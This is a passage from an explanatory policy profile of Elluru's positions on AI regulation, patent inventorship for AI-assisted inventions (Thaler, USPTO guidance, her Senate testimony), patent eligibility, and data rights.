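The government can combine approaches. In a draft statute, Dean Ball proposed national rules for AI developers while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. California, New York and Illinois have already gone further by regulating developers themselves, with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Combining sector regulation with specialist testing seems better than relying on either alone. Sector regulators can deal with hiring and medical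 software now, while specialists test the most capable models for dangers that no sector regulator is responsible for.

Elluru doesn't appear to have commented on any of the three proposals, and her IPWatchdog interview came out before the first version of the FRONTIER Act. In 2023 she supported exploring a new AI agency, which is compatible with the regulator the proposals would create, but she didn't tell the senators what powers such an agency should have.

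## What does she say about patents for inventions made with AI?

Elluru thinks companies should be able to patent inventions that AI helped to make, and even ones that it made largely by itself. In June 2026 she said the current test for who counts as an inventor was right for now. But she has warned since 2023 that the law won't work once AI can do all of the inventing.

### Only people can be inventors

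The legal problem began when Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and listed his AI system as the inventor, saying it had conceived both without human help. The Patent Office called the applications incomplete. The Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which normally means a human being. Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation, but the court held that policy arguments could not override the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the rule is settled nationwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026).

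The court didn't decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help. The person must still have conceived the invention. If the AI conceived it, the patent may have no valid inventor.

Naming a person anyway is risky. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit invalidated Fortress Iron's patents on railings because the company had left a Chinese inventor off its applications. Judge Alan Lourie wrote that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and the law provides no way to correct the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026). An owner can often correct a mistake about which people invented something, but not if no human invented it. A company that knew no human had invented it and named its staff anyway could also be accused of inequitable conduct, meaning misconduct towards the Patent Office, according to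 Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026).

### A drug that an AI system finds

In her June 2026 interview with IPWatchdog, Elluru gave a test case for whether a person has invented a drug developed with AI. The person identifies a disease target, which is something in the body that a drug could act on. An AI system then searches a collection of molecules by itself, runs simulations, tests possible solutions and produces a promising treatment.

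The Patent Office published its current rules for examiners in November 2025, in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. An inventor may take ideas from it, but must have settled on one particular solution. A broad aim or a plan for finding a solution isn't enough. The inventor has to know every element of the claim so clearly that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research.

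The person in Elluru's example fails this test when the search begins, because they know what they want the drug to act on but not which molecule will do it.

It's less clear whether they pass once the AI system shows them the molecule. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Salsberg of Novartis argued that an invention isn't conceived until someone recognises and appreciates it. On that view, the person who reads the results and understands their value could be the inventor. But if a human chemist had found the molecule, the inventor would be the chemist, not the person who read the chemist's report. It's hard to see why reading a computer's report should count for more. The molecule in Elluru's example therefore probably has no inventor, unless a court accepts Salsberg's argument.

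The person could improve their chances of being considered the inventor by doing more of the work. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes two prompts compared by the law firm Nixon Peabody. One gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet specific conditions. The other asks for any possible treatment in all the available cancer data. Someone who uses the vaguer prompt would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. Similarly, a chemist who changed an AI system's molecule to make it less toxic might be the inventor of the new version, but not of the original.

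An examiner might never notice the problem, because the Office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, suspects that applicants will lie, the Office will let them, and the patents will be vulnerable in court (PCMag's *US Patent Office* (2025)). The guidance doesn't bind courts, and judges had not ruled on its approach as of November 2026, 商傳媒 reported. A drug company could therefore get its patent, pay for years of clinical trials, and then lose the patent when it sues a competitor.

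The Office's first guidance, from February 2024, had used a different test. At least one person had to contribute significantly to each claim, even if the AI system also did enough that a human in its place would have been a co-inventor. Just naming the disease target would probably have failed that test too. But a person who designed the search to produce a particular kind of molecule might have passed, even if the AI system did the rest.

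The Office withdrew that test because it came from disputes between human co-inventors. The Congressional Research Service thinks the replacement is simpler but arguably less clear about cases where AI supplies the core idea. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), an article from the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, is more critical. It argues that the Office has confused who conceived an invention with whom the law allows an applicant to name. The firm wants Congress to let the owner of an invention apply without naming any inventor, which would remove the problem in Elluru's example.

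### Her argument in 2023

Elluru made her fullest case in her written answers to Senator Tillis after the hearing. It goes roughly like this:

1. Patents encourage people to invent and to publish what they invent. A patent is often the only thing a small company can offer in a deal.
2. Most people regard AI as a tool, but it's unclear what this means for a patent when the tool does what would make a person a joint inventor.
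3. Because of this uncertainty, companies may keep inventions secret, hide their use of AI, or invest less.
4. The problem will get worse as AI does more of the work and people do less.
5. The law should therefore make AI-generated inventions patentable.

She wrote that naming AI as an inventor "might be one way" to make these inventions patentable, but she did not say that it should be named. She wrote that the government should study the consequences and the alternatives. She thought naming AI as a co-inventor would raise much the same issues as naming it as the only inventor.

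Her second point to the senators was that someone could argue in litigation that an AI system was really a co-inventor, which would make the invention unpatentable. Law firms now recommend this tactic. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises companies accused of infringement to consider improper inventorship as a defence and to investigate how the patent's owner used AI.

But uncertainty alone can't justify her conclusion, because Congress could also end the uncertainty by refusing all patents on AI-generated inventions. Villasenor warned the senators that courts would then spend years arguing about how much AI is too much. Even so, Elluru's argument mostly depends on whether companies need patents to develop what AI invents.

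Drug companies probably still need patents for inventions made with AI. Salsberg pointed out that a new molecule is only the start of a long and risky process. Elluru and Iancu wrote in a January 2024 opinion article, *When inventors get an AI assist, who gets the patent?*, that inventing a medicine and bringing it to market can cost more than $2 billion. AI may make finding the molecule cheap, but someone still has to pay for the trials. The argument for patents is much weaker for software that an AI system designs in an afternoon and a company can sell the next week. Elluru came close to making this distinction when she told Tillis that the government should consider whether patent law ought to keep treating all technologies alike when some take much longer to develop and sell.

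### How the other witnesses disagreed

Abbott, who represents Thaler, brought a 3D-printed drinks container to the hearing. Thaler's AI system had designed it using fractal geometry, without anyone asking it to design a container. Abbott admitted it was difficult to drink from and effectively impossible to clean, but the British patent office found the design new, inventive and useful.

Abbott wanted Congress to stop patentability from depending on how an invention is made. Applicants would list the AI system as the inventor, so that people couldn't take credit for its work, and the system's owner would own the patent. He compared this to owning whatever your 3D printer makes. He takes the same approach to other AI laws. In his written testimony, Abbott (2023) criticised the draft EU AI Act for banning social scoring only when it is done by AI, because he thought it would be just as bad for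 a government to score its citizens with paper and pencil.

Abbott also called the United States an international outlier. This is hard to reconcile with Thaler's other losses in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and at the European Patent Office. South Africa granted him a patent, but its law doesn't require officials to examine whether an invention deserves one. Salsberg's complaint was narrower and more convincing. As far as he knew, no other country has anything like the American conception requirement, and Israel and Austria don't even require applicants to list an inventor.

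When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked the other witnesses about Abbott's ownership rule, Elluru asked what would happen when someone invents something with an open-source model. This case is difficult because, if thousands of people download a model, its developer might claim everything they invent with it, or each of them might count as the owner of their own copy. The developer could settle the question in the model's licence, but then the patent would go to whoever the licence specified, and Abbott's rule would have little effect.

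Villasenor avoids this problem by crediting whoever uses the system, even if they only lease it. He thinks conception already includes ideas that people form with tools that extend their minds, so Congress doesn't need to change anything. He also points out that an AI system can't sign an inventor's oath or testify in a lawsuit. His approach would probably make the person in Elluru's drug example the inventor. But this person contributed a target and no molecule, so a court would have to stretch the idea of an extended mind a long way.

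Sheridan said that people were so involved in Google's work with AI that they were still the inventors, and she expected this to continue for the foreseeable future. She wanted the Patent Office to issue guidance and train its examiners. She doubted that an AI system needs the incentive of a patent, but she was more worried about whose skill an examiner should use to decide what is obvious if an AI system can be an inventor.

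Elluru answered that this problem will arise whether or not the law recognises AI as an inventor, because the person of ordinary skill who sets the standard will soon be using AI. She told Tillis that this will change what counts as new and non-obvious, though she wasn't sure that Congress would need to amend the statute.

This seems right, but it creates a problem for her position. If every chemist had software that could find the molecule in her example within a day, the company might persuade a court that its scientist was the inventor and still lose the patent because the molecule was obvious. Better AI could therefore make more inventions unpatentable even if Congress solves the inventorship problem. She didn't explain how this fits with her view that it is "critical" for AI-generated inventions to be patentable.

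### Has she changed her mind?

In 2023 Elluru told Tillis that the uncertainty was already harming the patent system. By June 2026 she sounded much less worried about the present. IPWatchdog reports that she agreed the Patent Office's inventorship framework was workable for current AI tools, and quotes her as saying "I do think that's the right analysis right now."

This is mostly a change of emphasis, and it began much earlier than 2026. SCSP and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held three workshops on AI and inventorship with companies, officials and academics in the year before CSIS published *When AI Helps Generate Inventions, Who Is the Inventor?* (2024). In that paper, Elluru and Iancu wrote that current law was sufficient for the AI of the time, and that most participants did not want to recognise AI as an inventor. But they asked for guidance on difficult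 cases and predicted an "inevitable future" in which AI would challenge the law.

The two positions could both be true, since the law may be good enough to protect most inventions made with AI while companies remain unsure how it applies to the difficult ones. Two weeks before the CSIS article, Elluru and Iancu had complained that the law was unclear about how much a person has to contribute. They thought the people involved should count as the inventors, which is closer to Villasenor's view than to Abbott's.

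Her view of the future has hardly changed. In 2023 she wrote that the human-only rule would not be workable if AI could do any task that a person can. In 2026 she used the drug example to raise the same concern about more autonomous systems. She also said that adversarial countries might change their laws to protect what AI invents. The article's warning that nobody will invest in something they can't own came from the podcast's host, not her.

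It's also unclear which test she was endorsing. IPWatchdog describes it as whether a person made a significant contribution to conception, which is close to the 2024 test that the Office had withdrawn seven months earlier. The podcast recording might show whether she or the host chose those words.

The situation she described as "right now" may not last long. Two months after her interview, Sterne Kessler wrote that AI was already inventing or co-inventing molecules, including new antibiotic structures and redesigned proteins. If so, companies may already be trying to patent the kind of work in her example.

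### Which AI inventions are eligible?

An AI invention can have an undisputed human inventor and still be ineligible for a patent. Courts treat mathematical formulas as abstract ideas, and much of AI is easy to describe as mathematics. Elluru told IPWatchdog that eligibility law was "still very confusing" and was one of the problems she would prioritise.

Judges apply a two-step test that the Supreme Court developed in the 2010s. They first ask whether the claim is directed to something the courts exclude from patenting, such as an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a genuine application. Running the idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Court rejected patents on using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that only one side of a financial deal pays.

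The Patent Office issued guidance on AI and eligibility in 2024 and reaffirmed it in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes several of its examples:

| Invention | Eligible? |
|---|---|
| A chip with a specific arrangement of hardware for a neural network | Yes |
| A general method of finding anomalies in data with a trained neural network | No |
| A general method of analysing mixed speech with a neural network | No |
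| A particular method of separating the voices and recombining them without the unwanted ones | Yes |

Several commenters complained that the examples were too easy or unrealistic. C4IP, which Iancu co-chairs, thought the guidance might make AI patents unnecessarily hard to get. The High Tech Inventors Alliance thought it conflicted with *Alice* and wanted the Office to withdraw it.

Courts can also invalidate patents that the Patent Office has granted, sometimes after years of litigation. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute sued Amazon in 2018, claiming that Amazon's Echo devices infringed the university's machine-learning patent. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld a decision that the patent was abstract and therefore invalid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026). Elluru complains about this kind of unpredictability.

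She told Tillis that courts had steadily excluded more inventions from patent eligibility since 2010, and that this hurts small companies most because a patent may be all they have to attract investors. She told Coons that eligibility was generally not a hurdle in Europe, where the exceptions are narrow. She said China seemed to be moving in the same direction, though it had stopped publishing some of its patent data in 2020. She wanted American law to be consistent with allies' laws so that companies don't face different barriers in each country.

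Elluru makes two separate complaints, that the law is unpredictable and that it excludes too much. Congress could fix only the first by writing a clear but strict rule. There is also good reason to exclude some things, because a patent on finding anomalies with a neural network could let one company charge hospitals, banks and factories for using a basic technique. Elluru didn't tell the senators what she would exclude.

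At least two bills in Congress address patent eligibility, S. 1546 in the Senate and H.R. 5811 (Section 7) in the House. Both were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in January 2026.

### Should companies own data?

Coons ended the hearing by asking Elluru whether the United States should explore another possible kind of IP, rights in data, which China was reportedly experimenting with. She agreed only that it should explore them.

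She told Tillis that good datasets take talent, money and time to build, especially synthetic ones, which computers generate. A new right might encourage companies to build more of them, but it might also help large companies keep data away from new competitors. She wanted the government to study both possibilities, and how broad the right should be and how long it should last.

She also wanted to combine companies' data with the government's, for instance to find weak points in supply chains. A right to exclude others could make this harder. But companies already keep much of their data to themselves. They might share more of it if the law protected it from copying, much as inventors disclose their inventions in exchange for patents.

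Elluru was firmer about source code. She wanted the government to protect American code from theft, but she didn't want untrusted foreign suppliers to hide their own code from regulators by claiming it as a trade secret.
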